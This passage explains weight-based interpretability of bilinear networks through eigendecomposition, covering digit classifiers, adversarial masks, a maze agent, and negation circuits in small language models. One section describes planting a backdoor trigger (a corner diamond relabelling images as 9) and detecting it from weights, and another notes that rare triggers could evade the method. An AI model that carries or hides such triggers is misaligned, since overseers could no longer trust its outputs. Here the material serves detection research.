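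In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues had instead searched each new model for the eigenvector that best matched a given one. They compared the eigenvectors as pixel patterns because each model has its own embedding. Among models of the same size, the best match had a similarity of around 0.9 for roughly the first five positive eigenvectors of each digit. Even a model with only 30 dimensions had matches of 0.5 to 0.6 for the leading eigenvectors, and patterns with such moderate similarity still look alike in the example they show, for the digit 3. Choosing the best match raises the scores, so the later comparison by rank is the stricter test.

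Random directions give too low a baseline for judging a cosine similarity of 0.8. In a space of 784 pixels, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, but digits occupy the middle of the image and consist of smooth strokes, so two unrelated patterns of this kind will overlap considerably more. Comparing the eigenvectors of different digits would better show how much of the 0.8 is specific to the digit.

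### Overfitting at the edge of the image

In models trained without noise, the eigenvectors have large weights on scattered pixels near the border of the image, where handwriting rarely reaches. If the few training images with handwriting on one of these pixels happen to show a 3, training can lower the error by giving that pixel a large weight for 3, even though the connection is an accident of the dataset. Such weights barely affect test accuracy, because the pixels are nearly always dark in the test images too. But they are easy to see in plots of the eigenvectors, and Pearce and colleagues propose inspecting eigenvectors to find overfitting.

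To remedy this, they add Gaussian noise to every pixel during training. They put the size of an average digit at about 0.3 and vary the size of the noise up to 1. At 1, a digit is heavily distorted but still recognisable. As the noise increases, the border weights disappear and the eigenvectors look more like digits.

A small calculation suggests why this works. Suppose a pixel pattern has weight 1 on 20 pixels along a stroke and weight 4 on 5 border pixels. For a digit that contains the whole stroke and leaves the border dark, the dot product is 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each pixel gives the dot product a standard deviation of $0.5 \times \sqrt{20 + 5 \times 16} = 5$. Without the border weights, it would be $0.5 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$. The border weights therefore more than double the random variation on every image but help with only a few, so they do more harm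 than good when training includes noise.

In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues added noise before every layer as well as to the image. This made the eigenvectors cleaner and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay made them cleaner still but returned accuracy to its original level. They conclude that many sets of weights perform equally well and that regularisation (constraints on training such as these) can steer a model towards the ones that are easier to read. The later experiments narrow down which noise matters, since noise on the internal activations alone had no measurable effect.

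Pearce and colleagues also tried several other common training techniques, and few of them helped:

| Training choice | Effect on the eigenvectors |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise on the image | Cleaner patterns, no border weights |
| Random black and white pixels | Less readable patterns and lower accuracy than with Gaussian noise |
| Smooth patches of noise | The worst noise they tried; overfitting remains |
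| Dropout (switching off random neurons) | Almost none, even at high rates |
| Shifting the images | Smoother patterns, with copies at several positions; overfitting becomes smooth patches |
| Rotating the images | Broader patterns; overfitting remains |
| Blurring the images | Slightly smoother patterns; overfitting remains |
| Weight decay | Fewer important eigenvalues, much the same eigenvectors |

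The ICLR paper contradicts itself about how noise affects the number of important eigenvectors. The main text describes the spectrum as lower in rank when there is more noise, which would mean fewer of them. The appendix, which measures this, finds the opposite. It uses the quantity

$$\frac{(|\lambda_1| + |\lambda_2| + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots},$$

which equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues have the same magnitude and the rest are zero. For the eigenvalues 3 and −1 of the two-neuron example, it gives $16/10 = 1.6$, somewhere between one important component and two. By this measure, noise raises the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay lowers it. Applied to the pixel weights of an eigenvector, the same formula counts the pixels that matter, and noise strongly affects this number while weight decay does not. The measurement deserves more trust than the remark in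 the main text. A researcher who trains with noise should expect clearer pictures but more of them, and can add weight decay to shorten the list.

A model may have learned something that ordinary test images never reveal. This can be a serious problem, though border pixels are a harmless case of it. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted such behaviour in a model. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on SVHN, then continued training with a small black diamond in the corner of 10% of the images and the label 9 on all of those. The model learned to classify 96% of the images with the diamond as a 9, while its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They compared versions of the model from before and after the change using a similarity score computed from the weights. The score measures how well two models' outputs would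 agree on purely random inputs.

On clean images, outputs were almost as similar between the two groups of versions as within one group, with a gap of only 0.09. The score computed from the weights had a gap of 0.24 for the whole model and 0.43 for the part that computes the logit for 9. Comparing the weights therefore showed both that the model had changed and which class the change concerned. Unlike the pictures of border pixels, this test needs an earlier version of the model to compare against. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detection of such changes more thoroughly than identification of the components responsible.

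### A classifier with a known rule

The decomposition is exact, so each eigencomponent contributes the calculated amount to the logit, but a person's description of a component can still be wrong. For example, "this one responds to the top stroke of a 5" is a guess from a picture. For a single image, one can at least check which components were active, as Pearce and colleagues did for a 2 that the model classified as a 7. The components for 2 respond mainly to a curve at the top and a line at the bottom, and this image had only part of each. Its straight top and steep downstroke activated the leading component for 7 more strongly. This explanation is plausible, but nobody knows the correct one to compare it with.

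For a task with a known answer, Pearce and colleagues used a puzzle by Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images labeled by a secret rule and invited others to work out the rule from the network. The rule labels an image "True" if it is similar to a target image, a handwritten 1, or to the target's complement, which has light and dark swapped, and "False" otherwise. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) found and confirmed the solution for the original network. According to Pearce and colleagues, this took a combination of methods, access to the dataset and a hint about what to look for.

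Pearce and colleagues trained a new classifier with a bilinear layer on the same task, because their method doesn't apply to the original network. They then decomposed the "True" direction minus the "False" direction. They consistently found one large positive eigenvalue, with the others at or near zero. Its eigenvector was positive on the strokes of the target and negative around them, and this component alone was enough to do the task.

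A four-pixel example shows why one component is enough. The target is $t = (1, 1, 0, 0)$, its complement is $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, and the eigenvector is $v = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, -1, -1)$.

| Image | $v \cdot x$ | $(v \cdot x)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Target $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Complement $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | −1 | 1 |
| Half of each $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

Squaring makes the target and its complement indistinguishable, as the rule requires. Subtracting a threshold, say 0.5, then makes the result positive for "True" and negative for "False". The biases supply this threshold, and the classifier's learned bias does make a negative contribution. Without biases, the model did poorly on new images.

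There were two smaller components besides the main one. One had a negative eigenvalue and seemed to penalise diagonal strokes, which are not part of the rule. Pearce and colleagues interpret both as slight overfitting that sharpens the boundary between the labels on the training images. Increasing the regularisation removed both components, which supports this interpretation.

This is good evidence that an eigenvector can recover a rule from the weights alone, but the task is nearly ideal for the method, because one squared dot product computes almost exactly whether an input is "similar to an image or to its complement". The researchers also knew the rule before they looked at the eigenvectors. A rule that needed several interacting components, or was far from quadratic, would be a harder test.

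### Masks that change the answer

If the leading eigenvectors for the digit 3 cause the model to classify images as 3s, adding the right pattern to an image of another digit should make the model classify it as a 3. Pearce and colleagues built such patterns, called adversarial masks, directly from the weights. They ran the model only to test the finished masks, whereas adversarial examples are usually made by running the model many times and adjusting the image until the output changes.

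Adding the eigenvector itself is a poor choice, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. Suppose $v_1 = (1, 0)$ belongs to the digit 3 and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ to the digit 8. Adding $v_1$ to an image raises the first dot product by 1, but it also raises the second by 0.6, so the mask promotes 8 as well. The mask $m_1 = (1, -0.75)$ avoids this:

$$v_1 \cdot m_1 = 1, \qquad v_2 \cdot m_1 = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0.$$

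Pearce and colleagues used the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse, to make such a mask for each of the ten leading positive eigenvectors. A mask changes the image more than its eigenvector would, since $m_1$ has length 1.25 and $v_1$ has length 1. It also no longer looks like the eigenvector. In their example, the eigenvector for 3 resembles the digit, but the mask made from it does not.

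The effect of a mask depends on the image because the dot product is squared. Adding $m_1$ changes the first component from $\lambda_1(v_1 \cdot x)^2$ to $\lambda_1(v_1 \cdot x + 1)^2$. This raises the square from 0.25 to 2.25 when $v_1 \cdot x$ is 0.5, but leaves it at 0.25 when $v_1 \cdot x$ is −0.5. The construction also doesn't prevent the mask from changing the components of eigenvectors outside the chosen set, including all those with negative eigenvalues.

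As a control, Pearce and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each mask, which preserves its brightness and overall size but destroys its shape. They used a model trained with noise, which should make it harder to fool, and averaged over masks from the top three eigenvectors. The real masks lowered accuracy significantly more than the shuffled ones and more often made the model output the digit they were meant to promote.

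The drop in accuracy is the weaker evidence. Training with random noise makes a model robust to speckle like that in a shuffled mask, so almost any smooth pattern might reduce accuracy more than the shuffled mask does. Masks made from other smooth patterns would have been a stricter control. The shift towards one particular digit is harder to explain without the eigenvectors, because there is no reason to expect a pattern that merely disrupts classification to favour 3.

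Pearce and colleagues made a second kind of mask from the overfitted border weights they had seen in the eigenvectors of a model trained without noise. These masks change only outer pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. They also outperformed the shuffled control, although they leave the digit itself untouched. Anyone who can read the border weights can therefore exploit them. Pearce and colleagues connect this result to a 2019 proposal by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that do predict the right answer in the training data but are easily disturbed.

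### A maze-solving agent

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) applied the method to reinforcement learning agents that play simple video games, including one in which a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. They replaced the ReLU layers of a standard network with bilinear ones, and the new agents matched the originals in four games and sometimes did better.

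Most layers of such a network are convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of the image. A bilinear convolution applies two filters at each position and multiplies the results. If we write the image patch under the filters as a vector, the computation at each position is that of an ordinary bilinear neuron. Its eigenvectors are themselves small filters, which Oozeer and colleagues call eigenfilters. The layer produces separate images called channels, each from its own pair of filters, and the output direction is now a combination of these channels.

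To find a meaningful output direction, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. They used 2,000 mazes with cheese at one fixed position and 2,000 without, and the probe distinguished them almost perfectly in many layers. They used the probe's main channel direction as the output direction for a bilinear convolution. The leading positive eigenfilter responded to various parts of the maze, but most strongly to the cheese. The leading negative eigenfilter reduced the response to the other parts, and together the two acted as a cheese detector.

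The main direction accounts for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and reaching 90% takes 16 directions. Most of the information about the cheese seems to bypass the bilinear convolutions. Probes on the output of these convolutions alone scored between 0 and 69%, compared with nearly 100% once the layer's input had been added back.

Oozeer and colleagues also deleted components while the agent was playing. Performance recovered fully when they kept two eigenfilters per channel, because this removes nothing. A single channel multiplies two dot products, so it depends on only two directions of its input, and its matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues, as their own plots show. When they kept only one eigenfilter per channel, which does change the model, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves on the way.

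Their experiment on the final fully connected layer is more informative. They decomposed the direction for each action, such as moving left, and found many eigenvalues of noticeable size but one much larger than the rest. The agent still solved nearly all the mazes when they kept only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue for each action. As with digits, a very small part of the decomposition is enough for success, though this is again a lenient measure. In a separate test, they removed the last bilinear convolution entirely, and the agent still reached the cheese but took more steps.

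The eigenvectors were much harder to understand than those of the digit classifiers. Oozeer and colleagues had significant trouble interpreting them without data, and even the inputs that activated an eigenvector most strongly tended to be uninformative. Every eigenvector of a one-layer classifier can be viewed directly as an image, but in a deeper network its entries refer to the outputs of earlier layers, so researchers need another way to interpret it, in this case the probe.

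## What do the leading eigenvectors show in language models?

An eigenvector in a language model has hundreds of entries, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and cannot be viewed as an image. To find out what it responds to, researchers compare it with directions they already understand or search a body of text for the passages that activate it most strongly. Both methods have produced interpretable examples in small models, but analyses of larger models have relied increasingly on data in addition to weights.

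### Reading word combinations from a one-layer model

For their 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer, one bilinear layer and about 22 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in simple language. To make the model easier to interpret, they left out biases and normalisation and used a lower-case vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, in which most common words are a single token. Removing normalisation didn't affect the model's prediction error, and it makes the following calculations exact.

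The bilinear layer's input in this model is the sum of the current token's embedding and the vectors that the attention heads bring from earlier tokens. A head multiplies the embedding of each earlier token by a fixed matrix $M$ and weights the results by how much attention it pays to each token. Suppose the earlier token is "said", the current token is a comma, and we want to know how far the two together raise the logit of a quotation mark. If $Q$ is the interaction matrix for the quotation mark and $e$ stands for an embedding, the strength of the combination is

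$$2\,(M e_{\text{said}})^T Q\, e_{\text{comma}}.$$

This number comes entirely from the weights. The text only determines how strongly the head attends to "said", which scales the number.

Pearce and colleagues ranked such combinations for the quotation mark, which in these stories only opens or closes speech. In one of the eight heads, 99 of the 100 strongest combinations were a speech verb, such as "said" or "shouted", followed by a comma or colon. Another head's largest values were for an earlier quotation mark followed by punctuation, where speech usually ends.

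The current token also interacts with itself, and this interaction gives the bilinear layer's contribution to word pairs. The layer seems to help mostly with word fragments that have several possible endings, such as "pre", which can begin "prepare", "prefer" or "precisely". A few pairs had high values but made no sense, possibly because of noise in the weights.

These lists are easy to read but very long. A single output token has about 134 million combinations of earlier token, current token and head. A researcher who doesn't know in advance what to look for needs a summary, which the eigenvectors provide.

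### The eigenvectors for "swim"

The main example in the workshop paper is the output token "swim". At first, Pearce and colleagues decomposed its plain unembedding direction. According to their July 2024 project page, the leading eigenvector responded to contexts related to the sea. The next was mostly grammatical and responded to phrases like "love to", which almost any verb can follow. Another component lowered the logit in the middle of the contraction "let's", where no verb fits.

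These are good reasons to raise or lower "swim", but they apply just as well to "run". Subtracting the average of the nine other verbs changes the question to why the layer raises "swim" relative to them.

To interpret the new eigenvectors, they looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly. Since the layer's input is a sum over tokens, so is its dot product with an eigenvector, and they could colour every token by its share. Four of the components show the range of results:

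| Component | Strongest contexts | Effect on "swim" |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth positive | An aquatic animal is the subject | Raises it |
| Second negative | Water without swimming, such as rain, puddles and baths | Lowers it |
| First negative | Words related to swimming | Lowers it |
| First positive | "Love to", or putting on clothes, at a pool or near water | Raises it |

The components for aquatic animals and for rain and puddles each have a single recognisable subject and an obvious connection to the output, as one would hope. The first negative component is surprising because it makes "swim" less likely in the contexts where one would expect it. Pearce and colleagues found similar components for other output tokens and suspect that these components correct predictions already in the residual stream.

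The leading positive component is polysemantic, combining two uses of the token "swim" that have little in common except water. The phrase "love to" is usually followed by a verb, while putting on clothes makes "swim" likely as the start of "swimsuit". The phrase "love to" also shows that subtracting the other verbs didn't remove all the grammar that verbs share.

A small example shows how this kind of mixing can arise. Let the input have three features, for a pool, the phrase "love to" and clothes, and suppose the layer raises "swim" when the pool occurs together with either of the other two. With the features in that order, the interaction matrix is

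$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its largest positive eigenvalue is $\sqrt{2}$, with the eigenvector $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{2}, 1, 1)$. This eigenvector contains all three features. "Love to" and clothes never interact, but they share a component because both interact with the pool. The eigendecomposition describes the function correctly, but a person would prefer two separate rules.

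Pearce and colleagues expect such mixtures to be common in language models. A text contains only a few of the many things a model can represent, so unrelated contexts can share an eigenvector and rarely interfere. Pearce and colleagues call their results on language preliminary and say that the strongest activations of most components have one subject. This doesn't show that each component has one meaning, because a component may respond to other contexts more weakly but far more often.

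### A circuit for negation

For the ICLR paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a deeper model on TinyStories, with six layers and about 33 million parameters. They took the output directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of the vocabulary. They trained these SAEs on the input and output of the bilinear layers, giving each one 2,048 features, four times the width of the residual stream. They then looked for a circuit, a small set of features and connections that together perform a recognisable task.

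The circuit they describe is in layer 4 and computes two output features, both active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One, which they call the not-good feature, raises positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice". The other, the not-bad feature, raises negative words such as "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The decoder directions of the two features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they point in nearly opposite directions. The features are best seen as two ends of a single axis, which the SAE has to store as two features because a feature's strength normally can't be negative.

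The not-good feature makes the word "good" more likely because the model predicts the next word, and describing a bad situation after "not" requires a positive word. In one of the stories that activate the feature, a mother tells her daughter to stay away from a ladder because it is not safe. Without the "not", one would expect a word like "dangerous" instead of "safe". The layer therefore has to combine the mood of the story with the presence of a negation.

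The interactions between input features match this explanation. For the not-good feature, input features for negative sentiment interact strongly and positively with those for negation. Neither kind interacts noticeably with itself, so neither has much effect alone. Pearce and colleagues compare this to logical AND, which is true only when both conditions hold. An input feature for positive sentiment has interactions of the opposite sign, so a happy context followed by "not" lowers the not-good feature. All the interactions they show are much larger than usual. The standard deviation of interactions across pairs of features is 0.004.

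The circuit diagram in the ICLR paper shows a group of input features as blue squares. Pearce and colleagues describe these as negative-sentiment features in one paragraph and as positive-sentiment features in the next. They must be negative, because the only positive-sentiment feature in the diagram has its own symbol, an orange triangle. Most of the 13 input features in the appendix also have negative labels, such as "crashing and breaking", "dangerous actions" and "a bad turn". One of the 13 is "body parts", which has no obvious role in negation, so the circuit is a little less tidy than the summary implies.

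The 2,048 input features form about 2.1 million pairs, and the diagram shows only the 15 strongest interactions, whereas the eigenvectors describe the whole matrix. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stand out from the rest. A made-up example shows how their eigenvectors, $v_+$ and $v_-$, produce an AND. Suppose negative sentiment has a dot product of 0.4 with both eigenvectors, positive sentiment has −0.4 with both, and negation has 0.4 with $v_+$ and −0.4 with $v_-$.

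| Features present | $v_+ \cdot x$ | $v_- \cdot x$ | $0.62(v_+ \cdot x)^2$ | $-0.66(v_- \cdot x)^2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Negation | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Negative sentiment and negation | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Positive sentiment and negation | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

A single feature activates both components about equally, and their contributions cancel because the eigenvalues have opposite signs. Negative sentiment and negation together activate only the positive component.

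Pearce and colleagues plotted the real input features by their cosine similarity with the two eigenvectors and found that features with related meanings cluster. They also plotted two directions that don't come from the SAE. One is the difference between the unembeddings of "bad" and "good", and the other is the layer's input when the text is just the word "not". Both coincide with the clusters, which supports the labels without relying on anyone's interpretation of an SAE feature.

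The clusters also show that the eigenvectors group related features that the list of interactions keeps separate. An SAE often divides one broad concept among several dictionary entries, which researchers call feature splitting. Here, crashing, danger and a bad turn are separate entries, but the layer treats them similarly when it computes the not-good feature. Pearce and colleagues suggest that eigenvectors partly solve feature splitting by finding what such entries have in common.

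The output computed from the two eigencomponents has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. A linear fit to this output therefore explains about 44% and 58% of the variation in activation (the squared correlations), and the other components account for the rest. Two directions out of 512 capture a large part of the computation, but describing it as an AND is a simplification.

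Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit. The example shows that a layer can contain a readable two-component circuit, but not how common such circuits are. They also don't report removing the two components from the model to see whether it then chooses the wrong word after "not". The causal evidence is therefore weaker than for the image classifiers, where they at least changed the input and saw the answer change.

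### How many eigenvectors does a feature need?

To find out whether the negation circuit is typical, Pearce and colleagues tested the output features of SAEs in three bilinear transformers. One was the TinyStories model, with 33 million parameters. They trained the other two, a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters and a 16-layer model with 335 million, on about 32 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. In each model, they chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through. For every feature, they computed the output from only the leading eigencomponents and measured its correlation with the feature's real activation, only on inputs where the feature was active.

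The average correlation was around 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered only the TinyStories model, the share of such features was 69%. Of nine random features from the largest model, seven had correlations above 0.75, including two that reached 0.96, and the lowest was 0.46. Low correlations occurred mostly in features that never become very active.

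The negation circuit is fairly ordinary by this measure, with its two components reaching 0.76 on active inputs. It therefore seems to have been cherry-picked because it is easy to explain, rather than because it is unusually simple. The result also holds on web text, which is encouraging because web text is much more varied than children's stories.

However, the correlation can be high even when the interaction matrix has many eigenvalues of moderate size beyond the top two. Real activations don't point in all directions equally, and if they mostly vary along the two leading eigenvectors, those two components will predict the output well. Pearce and colleagues accordingly conclude that the interactions behind large activations are low-rank, which is a claim about the layer on real text. The other components could matter more on unusual text. Unlike the correlation, the deleted eigenvalues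 could be used to bound the error for every input.

Testing only on active inputs also leaves out most of the data. In the TinyStories model, the SAE keeps 30 of its 2,048 features at each position, so an average feature is active on about 1.5% of tokens. Suppose a feature has activations of 6, 8 and 10 on three inputs, and the approximation gives 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. It would still be 1 if the approximation also gave 4 on thousands of inputs where the feature is off, since the test excludes them. So the test can show that a few eigenvectors predict how strong an active feature is, but not that they predict when it becomes active.

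Pearce and colleagues report that correlations are generally lower when they include the other inputs. They attribute this to the many small activations on those inputs, which they regard as noise. This may well be right for values close to zero, but anyone who wants to use a component to detect, for example, when a model is about to deny something has to know how often the component activates when it shouldn't.

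A more direct test would be to replace a layer with its leading eigencomponents and measure how much worse the model predicts text. "Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability" reports an equivalent test for digit classifiers but not for language models. Small errors in thousands of features could add up, and an average correlation can't show whether they do. It also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the eigenvectors, which the paper examines closely only in selected examples.

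### The result depends on the dictionary

The most informative check is in an appendix, where Pearce and colleagues varied how long they trained the SAE. They trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 in the largest model, each for twice as long as the one before. They then used two eigenvectors to approximate each feature that was active at least ten times in a sample of 100,000 activations.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
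|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The reconstruction error measures how far the SAE's output is from the original activation. The loss recovered measures how much of the layer's usefulness for prediction is kept when the SAE's output replaces that activation. Both improved by only around 10% from the shortest training to the longest, while the mean correlation more than tripled. The SAE with the shortest training therefore looks nearly as good as the one with the longest by the usual measures, even though two eigenvectors describe the features of the former very poorly.

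All five cases used the same bilinear layer and differed only in the output directions. The same weights can look simple or complicated depending on the outputs examined, so it makes little sense to call a layer low-rank without specifying the output directions.

One possible explanation is that a briefly trained SAE has directions that still mix several features. For example, suppose two perpendicular output directions each have an interaction matrix whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and the four corresponding eigenvectors are all perpendicular. Two eigencomponents describe either output exactly. The direction halfway between the outputs has four nonzero eigenvalues, two of about 0.71 and two of about −0.71, so two components capture only half of its matrix's squared norm. If further training separates the two outputs, the number of important eigenvectors falls from four to two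 for each, although the SAE's reconstruction may hardly improve.

The distribution of the correlations fits this explanation. In the SAEs with little training, the features fall into two groups, one with high correlations and one with low. With more training, the distribution shifts towards high correlations and the division disappears. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near convergence, where further training changes little. But the last doubling of training still raised the mean correlation from 0.52 to 0.59, so it hadn't levelled off.

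Even for the longest-trained SAE, the mean with two eigenvectors was lower than the mean in the main test with one. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the dictionaries in the training experiment were four times as large relative to the width of the model. But they suggest that a figure like 0.65 applies to a particular combination of model and dictionary, and could change considerably with another dictionary of similar quality by the usual measures.

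If features that match the model's own computation need fewer eigenvectors, researchers could use the correlation to decide when an SAE has trained for long enough, which reconstruction error doesn't seem to show. Pearce and colleagues don't test whether features with high correlations are also easier to name, so this use is only a possibility for now.

The dependence on SAEs weakens one of the method's main attractions, its independence from data. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues presented the eigenvectors as free of data dependence because they come entirely from the weights. That is true of the "swim" eigenvectors, although naming them required text. In the deeper models, only the step from a given output direction to its eigenvectors is independent of data, though the resulting formula still holds for text unlike any the SAE was trained on.

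This is still an advantage over methods that learn an approximation of the layer from examples. But it doesn't help when the SAE has no feature for a behaviour, because there is then no output direction to decompose. This may happen if the model responds to a rare trigger that never occurs in the SAE's training text. The image classifier with the planted diamond was easier to analyse because the trigger changed the logit for 9, and that direction was available from the start.

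## Why are there negative eigencomponents?

Negative eigencomponents are often as large as positive ones. The negation circuit has eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, and the leading output direction of the digit classifier has 0.34 and −0.35. Some negative components exist because the layer has learned to lower an output in certain contexts. Many others arise from multiplying two different linear projections of the input, and would appear even if the output never fell below zero. The sign can also depend on a choice of baseline that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

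### One neuron gives one eigenvalue of each sign

Take a single neuron, and let $w$ and $v$ again stand for its rows in $W$ and $V$. Its symmetrised matrix is $\tfrac{1}{2}(wv^T + vw^T)$. Suppose for now that both rows have length 1, and call their cosine similarity $c = w \cdot v$. Applying the matrix to the sum of the rows gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(wv^T + vw^T)(w + v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(c + 1)(w + v),$$

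so $w + v$ is an eigenvector. The same calculation for $w - v$ gives the factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(c - 1)$, and every direction perpendicular to both rows maps to zero. Rows of other lengths multiply the eigenvalues by $|w||v|$, so in general the two nonzero eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot v \pm |w||v|\big).$$

The dot product $w \cdot v$ is smaller in magnitude than $|w||v|$ unless the rows are parallel, so one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. For neuron 1 of the two-neuron example, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (1, 4)$, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 \pm \sqrt{17})$, or about 2.56 and −1.56. If the rows are parallel, the neuron computes a plain square, up to a constant factor, and has only one nonzero eigenvalue.

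The angle between the rows determines the relative size of the two eigenvalues. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, so an untrained neuron with rows of length 1 has eigenvalues of roughly 0.5 and −0.5. Training would have to turn the rows towards each other to shrink the negative eigenvalue. At a cosine of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.1.

### Many neurons, and a parallel in attention heads

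When an output direction combines several neurons, their matrices add up and some negative eigenvalues may disappear. If $k$ neurons contribute, the combined matrix has at most $k$ positive and $k$ negative eigenvalues. The output is zero whenever $w_a \cdot x = 0$ for every contributing neuron, and these inputs form a space of at least $d - k$ dimensions. On the space spanned by the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, the output is positive everywhere except at the origin. The two spaces therefore share only the origin, so there are at most $k$ positive eigenvalues. The same argument applies to the negative ones. If the $2k$ rows of the neurons are linearly independent, the interaction matrix has $2k$ nonzero eigenvalues, so there are exactly $k$ of each sign.

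This argument comes from O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, who applies it to attention. An attention head decides how much one token should attend to another by multiplying one token's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, and taking the dot product of the results. If we leave out position and a constant factor, a token's score with itself is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_i \cdot x)(k_i \cdot x),$$

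where $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the rows of the two matrices. This is the formula of a bilinear layer with $n$ neurons whose outputs are simply added. In GPT-2 small, $n$ is 64 and the vectors have 768 dimensions, so the symmetric part of a head's matrix should have 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 zeros. In O'Desky's terms, it is the sum of a hyperbolic form (equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues) and a zero form. The theorem covers all but exceptional choices of the two matrices, as long as $2n$ is no larger than the dimension of the vectors. O'Desky found equal counts in all 9,512 heads of 14 language models.

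In *The Self Hating Attention Head*, Migliarini (2025) studied a head in GPT-2 small that makes "cat" attend to "dog" but suppresses a token's attention to itself, and attributed the suppression to negative eigenvalues. According to O'Desky, Migliarini had counted 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in magnitude. But every head has 64 negative eigenvalues in total, including heads that don't suppress anything, so their presence alone can't explain the suppression. Their sizes and the directions of their eigenvectors could explain it, and Migliarini was able to adjust the suppression by changing the eigenvalues.

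The architecture makes the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues equal, but their sizes depend on training. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57% of heads, the negative ones dominate in 14%, and the rest are close to balanced.

The parallel is incomplete because attention usually compares two different tokens, and the antisymmetric part of the matrix then contributes to the score. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, keeping only the symmetric part of the heads' matrices raised the prediction error by a total of 0.39, while keeping only the antisymmetric part raised it by 2.60. The symmetric part matters more, but its eigenvalues don't fully describe a head, whereas they do fully describe a bilinear layer.

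A typical MLP layer has more neurons than input dimensions, so the theorem doesn't force its eigenvalues to balance, and training could in principle make all of them positive. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because about half the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix are negative. We should therefore expect negative eigenvalues in any bilinear layer, and only unusually large ones need an explanation.

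### Why an AND needs a negative component

One common reason for a large negative eigenvalue is that the layer has to detect two things occurring together. The simplest such function is the product of two input strengths $a$ and $b$, which can be written as a difference of squares:

$$ab = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(a - b)^2.$$

These two terms are the eigencomponents of the product.

| $a$ | $b$ | $\tfrac{1}{4}(a+b)^2$ | $-\tfrac{1}{4}(a-b)^2$ | $ab$ |
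|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

As in the negation circuit, the negative component cancels the positive one's response to a single input and vanishes when both inputs are present. (Setting $b = 1$ gives the pair of opposing components that represents a linear function in a layer with biases.)

Positive eigencomponents alone can't represent every interaction between features. Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, have no effect separately but raise the output together. Their joint contribution is then proportional to $ab$, so reversing the sign of one feature makes the output negative. A sum of squares with positive coefficients can't be negative, so at least one eigenvalue must be.

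A negative eigenvalue can also occur when two features each have some effect alone. If their self-interactions are $s$ and $t$, both positive, and the interaction between them is $q$, the matrix for the two inputs has a negative eigenvalue exactly when $q^2 > st$. The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ from the two-neuron example meets this condition, since 4 is greater than 1, and its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. If each 2 were replaced with 0.5, the eigenvalues would both be positive, at 1.5 and 0.5.

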